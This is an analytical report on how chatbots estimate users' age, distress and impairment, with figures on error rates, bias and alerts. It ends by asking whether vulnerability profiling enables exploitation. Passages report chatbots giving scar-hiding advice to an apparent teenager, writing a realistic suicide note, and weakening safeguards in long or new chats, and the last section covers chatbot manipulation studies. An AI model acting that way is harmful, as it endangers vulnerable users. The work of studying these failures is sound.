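
Suppose a system's estimates are right on average, its errors follow a bell curve, and its mean absolute error is 1.5 years, close to the best in the Australian trial. It will classify about 40% of people aged 17 and a half as adults, but only 3% of those aged 14 and a half. It will classify about 40% of people aged 18 and a half as minors, about 3% of those aged 21 and a half, and almost nobody aged 30. These figures assume an idealised system. The systems in the trial overestimated teenagers' ages, so they would pass more minors than this.

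If the company accepts only people who look 21 or older, the share of 17-and-a-half-year-olds who pass falls from 40% to 3%, but the check turns away 91% of people aged 18 and a half. The buffer shifts the errors from older teenagers to young adults, who then need another way to prove their age. According to Educated Guesswork, companies typically use a buffer of two to five years. With a pass mark of 20, Yoti's system turns away only 0.12% of 30-year-olds, according to the company's own data.

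Age inference from behaviour should have the same problem, because turning 18 changes someone's legal status but not their homework, their friends or the hours they keep. The evidence available to a predictor is almost the same the week before the birthday as the week after.

This makes a single miss rate hard to interpret. If most of the minors OpenAI misses are a few months short of 18, a 12% rate is less alarming than if many of them are 13. Rules that New York's attorney general has proposed for social media would set separate limits by age. A check could wrongly accept up to 15% of 17-year-olds, 8% of 16-year-olds, 2% of those aged 14 or 15, and 1% of those aged 8 to 13. An overall rate of 12% could meet those limits only if more than half of the minors checked were 17. OpenAI would have to publish its results by age for anyone to tell how close it comes.

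### Estimating age from speech and text

A typed conversation gives much less evidence of age than a face does. The studies below test age prediction from language alone, which is harder than OpenAI's task because OpenAI also uses account signals.

In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models recordings of American children and asked whether the speaker was over 13. One set of recordings came from 28 children aged 5 to 10 and the other from 250 pupils aged about 8 to 11, so the correct answer was always no. Depending on the model and condition, 2.5% to 42.5% of the answers were yes.

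The researchers then gave the models transcripts of the same half-minute clips from the older group. From the audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 11.6% of the children to be over 13, and a version of GPT-4o judged 2.5% to be. From the transcripts, each model judged more than half of them to be over 13. Cutting the clips to about six seconds increased the errors, and Gemini's average estimate from the transcripts rose from 11.3 years to 16.2. With little information, the models guessed too old, which is the dangerous error for a check meant to protect children.

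A transcript leaves out a child's spelling mistakes and typing habits, so typed chats may contain more clues. The models are also no longer new and weren't built for this task. No adults took part, so the study can't show how many adults the same models would mistake for children.

Some of the errors came from outside the models. Gemini at first estimated the younger children's average age at 36.8 years, when it was actually 7.4, because a software fault had garbled the recordings before they reached the model. Gemini still gave confident descriptions of mature adult voices. The team spent months looking for the cause, and a company running such a check would have seen no error message.

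Reported error rates also depend on how a company treats a model's refusals to answer. GPT-4o's miss rate on the six-second clips was 42.5% among the answers it gave. Treating every refusal as a child would lower the rate to 14.7%, while treating every refusal as an adult would raise it to 80.1%. OpenAI's 12% may similarly depend on how the company treats accounts with too little history to judge.

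In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of error in typed conversations. They built 8,328 conversations in Chinese, some from anonymised requests for emotional support and others from the topics of school textbooks and adult courses. In the 1,665 test conversations, nobody states their age or school year. The adults are deliberately hard to tell from teenagers, because many are also students or have similar personal troubles.

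One age-check system must first work out whom each clue is about. A mention of a maths exam could refer to the user, the user's daughter or the user's own schooldays 20 years earlier. The system must quote the words it relies on and treats the user as an adult if the evidence is insufficient. This approach improved the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, by 6.4 percentage points over simply asking the same family of model for a verdict.

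That is a useful improvement, but the scores can't be assumed to hold on a real service. The conversations are synthetic, and half of those in the test belong to minors, so the same detector would have a lower PPV on a service with a smaller share of minors.

### Who gets misjudged

In the Australian trial, the mean absolute error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for people with the darkest. The error for the darkest group was 18% higher than for the lightest, just within the 20% gap that the trial treated as acceptable. Dark skin reflects less light into the camera, so the software has less detail to work with, and developers have often trained their systems on too few dark-skinned faces.

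An average error doesn't show whether a system tends to guess too old or too young. The Age Check Certification Scheme reports that the systems passed under-age people more often if they had darker skin. A dark-skinned 15-year-old may therefore be more likely than a white classmate to lose protections meant for both. The trial found no statistically significant disadvantage for Indigenous Australians, but it tested too few of them to rule one out.

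Some systems were also less accurate near the age limit for people who look female, and for older adults, according to the summary page of the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D*. Poor light, cheap cameras and partly covered faces led to more mistaken rejections. Some of the adults who are wrongly rejected can't easily fix the problem by trying again.

A selfie check also works only if people can point a camera at their own face. In May 2026 Seamus, a user of AppleVis, a forum for blind and partially sighted people, wrote in *Help with age verification* (Seamus, 2026) that Anthropic had paused his Claude account because it thought he was a child. The check never recognised his face, and he was still waiting for an identity document. He had 28 days before the verification link expired, and he feared losing months of saved chats.

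In November he reported that he had regained access. Yoti's app had let him try a video test in which he read words aloud after his phone's screen reader spoke them to him. That didn't settle his age either, so he had to photograph a state identity card and then scan a code from a second device. He managed partly because he has enough sight to find the code on a screen. His account shows that a nominally available route can take a disabled adult six months, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

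Age checks flag other adults because of how they live or what they write about. After OpenAI rolled out its age check in January 2026, some adults, including paying subscribers, complained that ChatGPT had put them in its teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggests that new accounts, late-night use and an interest in topics popular with teenagers could each contribute. That is plausible, but it is a guess based on the signals OpenAI has named, and complaints on Reddit can't show how many adults were misclassified. Adult students are obvious candidates for this error, and Zhang and colleagues included them among the hard cases in their test.

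Documents are more accurate than selfies for people who have them. About 9% of American adults have no valid driving licence, and though some have a passport, others have no official document. Educated Guesswork counts these people as errors because the system turns them away even though they are old enough. On that basis, for an audience with Facebook's age range, a selfie check with a pass mark of 20 would wrongly reject about 7% of adults, while a check that accepted only driving licences would reject about 11%. For Pornhub's younger audience, each would reject about 13.5%.

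Offering both methods helps because someone who fails one may pass the other. But Rescorla estimates that around a fifth of American 18-year-olds could pass neither, assuming that looking young and lacking a licence are unrelated.

This matters more for a chatbot than the overall averages suggest, because the adults a behavioural predictor is most likely to flag are probably those just over 18. They are also the adults most likely to fail a selfie check and among the least likely to hold a licence. Appeals that rely on a selfie or licence therefore work badly for 18-year-olds, who will need them most, even though they work well for 40-year-olds.

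### Minors who evade the checks

The errors discussed so far don't involve deception, but some minors will try to pass as adults. There seems to be no published figure for how many succeed on any chatbot.

New York's proposed rules would require companies to detect at least 98% of attempts to get around an age check, but a meaningful figure would be hard to produce. As Rescorla points out, the result would depend on which attempts the testers included. If 99 out of 100 attempts were crude and the system caught them all, it would score 99% even if the method used in the other attempt worked every time. Once that method became widely known, the score could fall sharply without any change to the system. It is also unclear how a company could count cases in which an adult willingly passes the check for a child.

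TechRepublic reports that Meta has blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s in Australia. We can't calculate how often age checks are wrong from that count, because it leaves out the under-16s who still have accounts.

The evidence on repeated attempts is better. Stewart and colleagues played recordings of children to Gemini with different kinds of background noise, and only 6.1% of its answers put a child over 13. But they asked 27 times about each child, and 68% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. If the answers had been independent, about 82% would have passed. The lower figure suggests that Gemini's mistakes were partly concentrated among particular children, some of whom it consistently judged to be older.

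The researchers also tried accepting a speaker as over 13 only if the model both classified them as over 13 and estimated their age as at least 13. This cut the error rate per recording to below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and condition. With one model and the six-second clips, 24% of children still passed at least once. So even when the error rate per check is low, a child who keeps trying can have a good chance of getting through unless the company limits attempts.

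Behavioural prediction is less exposed to repeated attempts, because there is no single check to retake, but it can still miss children. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* notes that a child who shares a computer or an account with a parent may have a usage record that looks like an adult's, without meaning to deceive anyone. A check on accounts also can't reach people who don't have one. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) points out that people can use Gemini without a Google account, and that teenagers who meet a strict check may move to a chatbot with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's miss rate would not include those teenagers.

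## Can a chatbot tell that a user is in distress or impaired?

A chatbot can often recognise distress when a user states it directly, for example by saying they want to die. Indirect signs and signs spread over many messages are harder to recognise, and there is little evidence that chatbots can detect mania, intoxication or cognitive decline from ordinary conversation. Mistakes about distress or impairment are also harder to correct than mistakes about age, because an adult whom OpenAI takes for a teenager can show a passport, while someone wrongly judged suicidal has no document to disprove it.

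### How a distress classifier works

A distress classifier scores the text it reads, and the company's software raises a flag if the score passes a threshold.

Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan active conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicide and self-harm. This classifier is separate from the Claude model that writes the replies. It flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The user then sees a banner with ways to call a helpline, chat with a trained person or find resources for their country. Anthropic does not give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

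What a classifier can detect depends on how much text it reads. Suppose a user says they won't be around next month, and ten messages later asks how to find a new home for a cat. The question is ordinary on its own, so a classifier that reads one message at a time would miss the connection. One that reads the whole conversation could catch it, but not if the user wrote the earlier message in another chat the day before.

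OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about signs of danger in earlier chats, for use in later ones. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make an innocent question look like a warning sign in a later chat.

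The model that writes the replies can also help detect users in distress. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to notice signs of distress, and in 2025 the company began moving sensitive conversations from some models to others it considered safer.

### What a flag triggers

| Response | Who receives it | Does a person review it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | The user | No |
| More careful reply, or a switch to another model | The user | No |
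| Parental alert | A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager | Yes |
| Trusted-contact alert | An adult whom the user has chosen | Yes |

Sending an alert should require a higher threshold than showing a banner, because a mistaken alert does more harm. It informs someone else that the user may be suicidal, which could frighten a parent or start a confrontation at home.

OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025. According to its announcement of parental controls, *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), a small team of specially trained people reviews a teenager's conversation if the software detects possible self-harm. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. The company accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, and considers this better than staying silent.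 In July 2026 it added alerts for parents whose teenager's account it bans for violent activity. The new alerts are not meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

Adults got a similar feature in May 2026, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to reach out to them directly. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but doesn't see the conversation.

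OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that if the user gets no warning, nobody reviews the conversation for this purpose or notifies the contact. Warning the user is fairer than alerting the contact secretly, but it may also teach some people to stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, which would make them harder to detect.

Both kinds of alert work only if somebody has set them up. Someone already in crisis may find it difficult to set up a trusted contact, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

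Parents who have linked accounts with a teenager may still not receive an alert. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of such failures. The classifier could have failed to detect the danger, a reviewer could have dismissed it, or the message could have failed to arrive, and each would need a different remedy.

OpenAI has been more hesitant about contacting the emergency services. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in early September 2025 it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy. By the end of that month, OpenAI was working out when to contact the emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it couldn't reach a parent.

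### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the main public estimates of how common these states are among chatbot users.

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

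The two figures for suicide measure slightly different things. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so even these small shares represent many people. If the shares had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

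OpenAI calls the figures its best estimates and warns that they may change substantially as its methods and users change. The figures describe what people write, and OpenAI did not diagnose anyone. They also cover one week at a time, so the share of users who show such signs at some point in a year could be much higher.

No newer estimate seems to be public. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave none, and NPR was still using the October 2025 data in September 2026. The figures therefore predate most of OpenAI's current safeguards and all of its current models.

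### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something this rare. Suppose a classifier checks a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If its sensitivity is 90%, it flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users. Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 12%.

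Higher specificity helps a great deal:

| Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False flags per million users | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% |

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where it compares its detectors to a medical test for a rare disease.

The same problem affects the prevalence estimates. Suppose OpenAI had counted the users a detector flagged, and the detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. If the true share were about 0.056%, the detector would flag 0.15% of users, so the estimate would be almost three times too high. OpenAI may well have corrected for such errors, but it doesn't explain how.

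Checking every message gives a classifier more chances to be wrong about the same person. If a user sends 100 harmless messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the user has a 63% chance of at least one false flag that week, assuming the errors are independent. To lower that chance to 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

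Human review can remove many of the false alarms. In the example with 99% specificity, if reviewers dismiss 90% of the false flags and keep 90% of the correct ones, the PPV rises from 12% to 55%. However, the system as a whole then misses 285 of the 1,500 people instead of 150.

With 900 million users, the same classifier would raise about 10 million flags a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take around 21,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so it presumably sends reviewers far fewer cases. This is partly because trusted-contact alerts apply only to users who have enrolled.

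### Clinical prediction and Facebook's system

Psychiatrists had trouble predicting suicide long before chatbots existed. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. It found that known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over those 50 years.

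Questionnaires and other clinical scales do little better. In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter and colleagues (2017) found that about 5.5% of patients rated high-risk by such scales later died by suicide. About 26% later self-harmed, a higher figure mainly because self-harm is much more common. Statistical models trained on large sets of medical records face the same difficulty. Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 of them in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*. Most had good overall accuracy, but for deaths by suicide most had a PPV of 1% or less.

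A distress classifier has an easier task in one respect, since it only has to recognise what someone is expressing now, not predict what they will do months later. For the same reason, a correct flag doesn't show that the person will attempt suicide, and most of the 1,350 people correctly flagged in the example probably would not. A helpline banner is a reasonable response to someone who expresses suicidal thoughts, whatever they do later, but sending the police to their home is harder to justify on the same evidence.

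In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), Facebook announced that software would scan posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent. The software also used friends' comments, such as "Are you ok?", and passed worrying cases to human reviewers, who could send the person advice on getting help or contact local emergency services. Facebook reported that its detection had led to more than 100 checks by emergency workers in the previous month.

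The count of 100 doesn't show how many of those people were in danger, or how many others the software missed. Facebook seems never to have published the system's sensitivity or PPV. Card (2018) explained in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that one difficulty was that words such as "kill", "die" and "goodbye" are common in harmless posts. A chatbot company has the same difficulty and no comments from worried friends to help, though it usually has far more of the person's own words.

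### Tests on conversations

*SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test built from Chinese group chats, suggests that current language models are fairly good at ignoring harmless uses of alarming words. Models recognised conversations without any risk even after seeing only the first 30% of the text. In the same test, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, correctly classified 81.8% of conversations about a suicide attempt and 84.2% of those in which someone encouraged suicide. People talk differently in a group than to a chatbot, so these figures may not apply to chatbot conversations.

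*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) is closer to the chatbot case. It reports a test of a risk detector on 662 multi-turn conversations. Measured against the judgments of expert annotators, the detector had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%.

Those are good results for this set of conversations, but 499 of the 662 were unsafe. At that rate, about 95% of the detector's flags would be correct. If only 0.15% of conversations were unsafe, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct. The safe conversations in the test may have been unusually hard to tell from the unsafe ones, in which case the detector would raise fewer false alarms among ordinary requests for recipes or help with code.

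For self-harm alone, the reported specificity was 100%, but the test was too small to show that false alarms would be rare enough in practice. It included at most 376 conversations free of self-harm. A detector that wrongly flags 0.8% of such conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 376, and at a base rate of 0.15%, only around 15% of its flags would be correct. Testing whether specificity is nearer 99% or 99.99% takes many thousands of conversations free of self-harm.

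Evidence about delusions and mania is weaker. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford psychiatrists and found that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. The chatbots have changed since then. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, covering 13 conditions that included mania and psychosis. It rates one of the most popular apps an unacceptable risk. Both reports assess whole products and don't give a sensitivity or specificity for detecting delusions or mania.

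Delusions also present a problem that suicidal intent doesn't, because a chatbot can't check whether a user's neighbour is really following them. It has to rely on how implausible the belief is and how the person reasons about it, but some true stories sound implausible.

### Recognising distress and responding well

Many published scores measure how well a chatbot responds to distress, not how often it detects distress. A chatbot may recognise the danger and still give a harmful answer, or it may give a safe answer without recognising the danger, for instance if it refuses everyone who asks the same question.

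Common Sense Media's *Claude* describes a case in which Claude recognised possible self-harm only after giving advice. A tester using a teenager's account asked how to hide scars. Claude explained how to use make-up and clothing, then asked whether the scars came from self-harm.

Most of the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish measure how their chatbots respond. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 model gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. In conversations about other severe mental health problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to go wrong, so the scores don't measure performance in ordinary use. They also don't measure how many distressed users ChatGPT overlooks.

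The standard for a good response is uncertain. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they had each approved half at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

Independent tests vary in how well they separate the two abilities. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), researchers simulated conversations based on real cases, including psychosis and suicide, and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each reply made matters worse. They gave the judge a description of the person and the expected outcome, so it had advance information about the danger that a chatbot has to detect from the conversation.

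*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses simulated crises of 20 turns to score recognition and behaviour separately. A judging model marks each reply as recognising the risk, partly recognising it or missing it. The overall score is lenient. If all 20 turns contained a risk, a chatbot that partly recognised it in six and missed it in 14 would still count as having "partially recognized" the crisis. But a chatbot can't get full marks if it misses a turn about planning or attempting suicide.

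This score counts only the turns that contain a risk, so it can't show how often a chatbot flags a risk where there is none. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) includes simulated users at no, low, high and immediate risk of suicide. Clinicians rated 90 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. This design can reveal obvious overreactions, but 90 conversations are far too few to measure a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

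### Indirect language, fiction and dialect

People don't always say openly that they are in distress, so the simulated users in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* differ in how much they disclose. Some give only vague or ambiguous hints.

Claude can sometimes use such hints. When one of Common Sense Media's testers said they couldn't find joy in anything, Claude connected this with earlier signs of distress and asked directly about self-harm. Asking is a sensible way to resolve an ambiguous message because a wrong guess does little harm, whereas an alert based on the same message would be much riskier.

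Fiction writers may use explicit language about suicide without being in distress. Anthropic's classifier still flags stories centred on suicide. As a result, some writers see a helpline banner they don't need, but the banner may also reach people who describe their own feelings through a character.

The reply can still go wrong. When Common Sense Media's testers asked Claude for a suicide note for a fictional story, it wrote a realistic one. A novelist and a person in crisis could send the same request, and the classifier can't reliably tell them apart unless the rest of the conversation helps.

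Dialect and culture affect detection too. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai and colleagues studied Facebook posts by 868 Americans, half Black and half White. Frequent use of words such as "I" and "me" was associated with depression among White participants but not Black participants. Models that predicted depression from language performed much worse for Black participants, even when trained on posts by Black people. More varied training data might therefore not be enough to close the gap.

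That study concerned depression on social media, and current chatbots use different models. It is still a reason to ask for results by group, but OpenAI's prevalence estimates are not broken down by language, dialect or country. If its detector misses more people who write in some dialects, the estimates will understate distress among them.

### Long conversations

Long conversations give a detector more evidence, but they can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that its protections worked well in short exchanges but became less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

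Anthropic's tests from late 2025 show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of scenarios with several turns. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7% and 78%. The longer scenarios also tested more things, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

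In October 2025 OpenAI said its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it reported that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A score of 95% can't rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI did not give the scores before and after the training, so the improvement could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

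A detector with a high threshold waits for more evidence, so it might recognise the danger only near the end of a conversation. In *SuiChat-CN*, models recognised few of the conversations about suicide attempts from the opening part, and did much better only after seeing most of the text.

A test can hide this problem if it scores each exchange separately. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compared a model's scores for separate exchanges with scores for whole conversations and found that the averages were close. But the paper notes that scoring exchanges separately can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. A chatbot can therefore have a good average score even if it missed the one question about the cat that mattered.

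Starting a new chat can remove all evidence of a user's distress. After Common Sense Media's testers told Claude about suicidal thoughts, it refused to give them details about harmful substances, but it answered when they asked again in a new chat. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to prevent this in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, but the company again didn't give a starting score.

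### Mania, intoxication and cognitive decline

Mania is the best covered of these states, but the evidence is still thin. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but the figure combines the two, so we can't tell how many showed signs of mania. According to THE Journal, the company planned in 2025 to teach ChatGPT to notice when someone feels invincible after going without sleep. That is a sensible clue, but a student who has stayed up all night to finish an essay may briefly sound similar.

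Psychiatrists usually diagnose a manic episode only when someone's mood and energy have been abnormally high for at least a week. A detector would therefore do better with several days of conversations, which might show that a user was writing far more than usual and at all hours. In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries that cover self-harm and harm to others, but it did not mention using them for mania.

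There seems to be no published test of whether intoxication can be detected in chatbot conversations. *A Computational Approach to Automatic Prediction of Drunk-Texting* (Joshi et al., 2015) showed that tweets contain some signs of drinking. The researchers identified drunk tweets by their hashtags, so the study covers people who wanted to announce that they were drunk. Someone who asks a chatbot for investment advice after a bottle of wine may write differently. Spelling mistakes could be a clue, but people who are tired, dyslexic or writing in a second language make them too.

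Voice may be more informative. Suffoletto and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Alcohol Intoxication Using Voice Features*, recorded 18 adults reading tongue twisters before and after drinking, and their software detected intoxication with 98% accuracy. The sample was small, and the software could compare each person with their own sober voice. A chatbot would need an earlier recording of the user sober to make that comparison.

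Research on cognitive decline also relies mostly on speech. In a 2020 contest, *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz and colleagues supplied recordings of 156 people, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease, describing the same picture. The best systems classified nearly 90% of the test speakers correctly.

A chatbot user hasn't agreed to describe a standard picture, and far fewer than half of users have dementia. If one user in 100 had it, only about 8% of the people flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have dementia. A single typed conversation would probably also give the detector less information than the recordings did. A gradual change in someone's writing over several years might be more revealing, but it could also reflect a new phone, a change of medication or a habit of dictating messages.

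## Does knowing who is vulnerable make exploitation easier?

A company that could tell when a user was manic, drunk or losing their memory could stop its chatbot from suggesting a risky investment to them. It could also choose that moment to suggest one. Set out as an argument, the profiling paradox runs like this:

1. To protect only the people who need it, a company needs a signal of who is vulnerable.
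2. The same signal predicts who will give in to pressure.
3. Whoever can use the signal gains when those people give in.
4. Building the signal therefore raises the risk that it was supposed to lower.

The last line doesn't quite follow from the others, because the signal also prevents some harm and exploitation may have been just as easy without it. Let *B* be the harm that the protective mode prevents, and Δ*E* the extra exploitation that the signal makes possible. Building the signal leaves vulnerable users worse off only if Δ*E* is greater than *B*. Most of the disagreement is about the size of Δ*E*.

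The premise that a signal is needed is hard to dispute, because a company without one has to treat everyone alike. Even a user who asks for extra protection supplies a signal by asking. The other two premises depend on evidence.

### How a signal can make exploitation pay

Suppose a shop's chatbot can press customers to buy an overpriced warranty. The shop gains £10 if a customer gives in and loses £1 of goodwill if they don't. Of its 1,000 customers, 50 are vulnerable and give in 30% of the time, and the rest give in 5% of the time.

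On average, the shop gains £2.30 by pressing a vulnerable customer (0.3 × £10 − 0.7 × £1) and loses 45p by pressing anyone else. If it pressed everybody, it would lose about £310, so a shop that cares only about money and can't tell its customers apart will press nobody. If it knew exactly who was vulnerable, it could press only those 50 people and gain £115.

A detector doesn't have to be very accurate to make exploitation profitable. One that classifies 90% of each group correctly would flag 45 vulnerable customers and 95 others. Pressing all 140 would still earn about £61, even though two-thirds of the flags are wrong. On these figures, pressing flagged customers is profitable whenever the positive predictive value (PPV) is above about 16%, so it would not be profitable with a PPV of 12%, as in the earlier example about suicidal intent.

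In this example, vulnerable customers were protected because there were too few of them to justify annoying everyone else, and the signal removed that protection. But the example assumes they are six times as likely as other customers to give in, which is roughly the second premise.

### Are vulnerable people easier to persuade?

Flagging a user as vulnerable could help an exploiter choose whom to pressure or what to say to them. Nearly all the recent trials are about what to say.

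Studies of whether tailored messages persuade people better than generic ones have had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to a person's bodily signals, reviews several of them. Messages that fit a person's personality or values have sometimes been more persuasive than generic ones, and GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents. Other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic message. In one, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages to suit individual readers, and these were persuasive but not significantly more so than untailored ones.

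Even the positive results tend to be small. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a study in which political adverts matched to personality were more persuasive, though the effect on each person was slight. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites another that found only modest gains over a well-made generic message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the question open, because most studies have used the same message for everyone.

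Tailoring can also backfire. In the donation trials in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. False flags could therefore reduce an exploiter's sales. If the shop sent the 95 customers flagged by mistake a sales pitch written for anxious people, fewer of them might buy the warranty than if it had sent a generic pitch.

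These trials mostly matched messages to personality, demographics or politics, not to how easily someone could be harmed. They also don't test exploitation like that in the warranty example, where the shop can use the same words on everyone it presses and profits entirely from choosing whom to press. People could differ greatly in how easily they give in even if trials find no effect from tailoring the wording.

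There is less evidence about those differences. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that compliance varied with how a chatbot framed its message, even on comparable tasks, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. It concludes that a user's susceptibility is not necessarily fixed. If so, a stored flag will predict who complies less well than a fresh one, and a flag for a passing state such as distress would quickly become less useful. However, some of the effects were still present a week later.

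What a person is vulnerable to also matters. The 15-year-old dieter may be an easy target for diet pills but no easier than anyone else to sell a phone case to. Someone short of money is a better prospect for an expensive loan, and someone with a gambling addiction is a better prospect for a free bet. So the second premise is more plausible for a specific flag, such as "worried about her weight", than for a general one, such as "minor". Unfortunately, a specific flag is also better for protection, because it wouldn't restrict the healthy athlete along with the dieter.

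### Facebook and insecure teenagers

In May 2017 *The Australian* reported that, in a leaked document, Facebook's Australian office had told advertisers the company could work out when young people, some only 14, felt stressed, insecure or worthless and needed a confidence boost.

Facebook replied that it had no tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said a researcher had done the analysis with anonymous data about groups, to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the results to target adverts.

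Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, contradicted this before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that the company identified when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers. For example, she said that when a girl deleted a selfie, the company saw a good moment to show her an advert for a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed her testimony as false and out of touch with reality.

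Both sides agree that Facebook analysed how young people were feeling and prepared the results with marketers in mind. They disagree about whether anyone acted on an individual teenager's feelings. Wynn-Williams worked at the company and was testifying to Congress, but no public record of a particular campaign seems to confirm her account. The document is therefore good evidence that a company saw commercial value in knowing how young people felt, but weaker evidence that it exploited anyone.

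Facebook's defence that it used only group data is also weaker than it may appear, because advertisers can exploit a group pattern without knowing how any one person feels. The marketing firm PHD had no data on any individual when it told advertisers that women felt less attractive on Monday mornings. An advertiser can exploit that pattern by choosing when to advertise.

### Gambling firms

A gambling firm's customer who deposits more after every loss and plays through the night may well have a problem, and is also likely to be losing a lot of money to the firm. In *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2020), a House of Lords committee said that 60% of the British industry's profits came from the 5% of gamblers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. A safer-gambling team and a marketing team could use the same customer's records to reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

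The New York Times reported a case like this in 2021. After a Sky Bet customer with a gambling addiction stopped betting, profiling software labelled him as someone to win back and estimated how much he would be worth if he returned.

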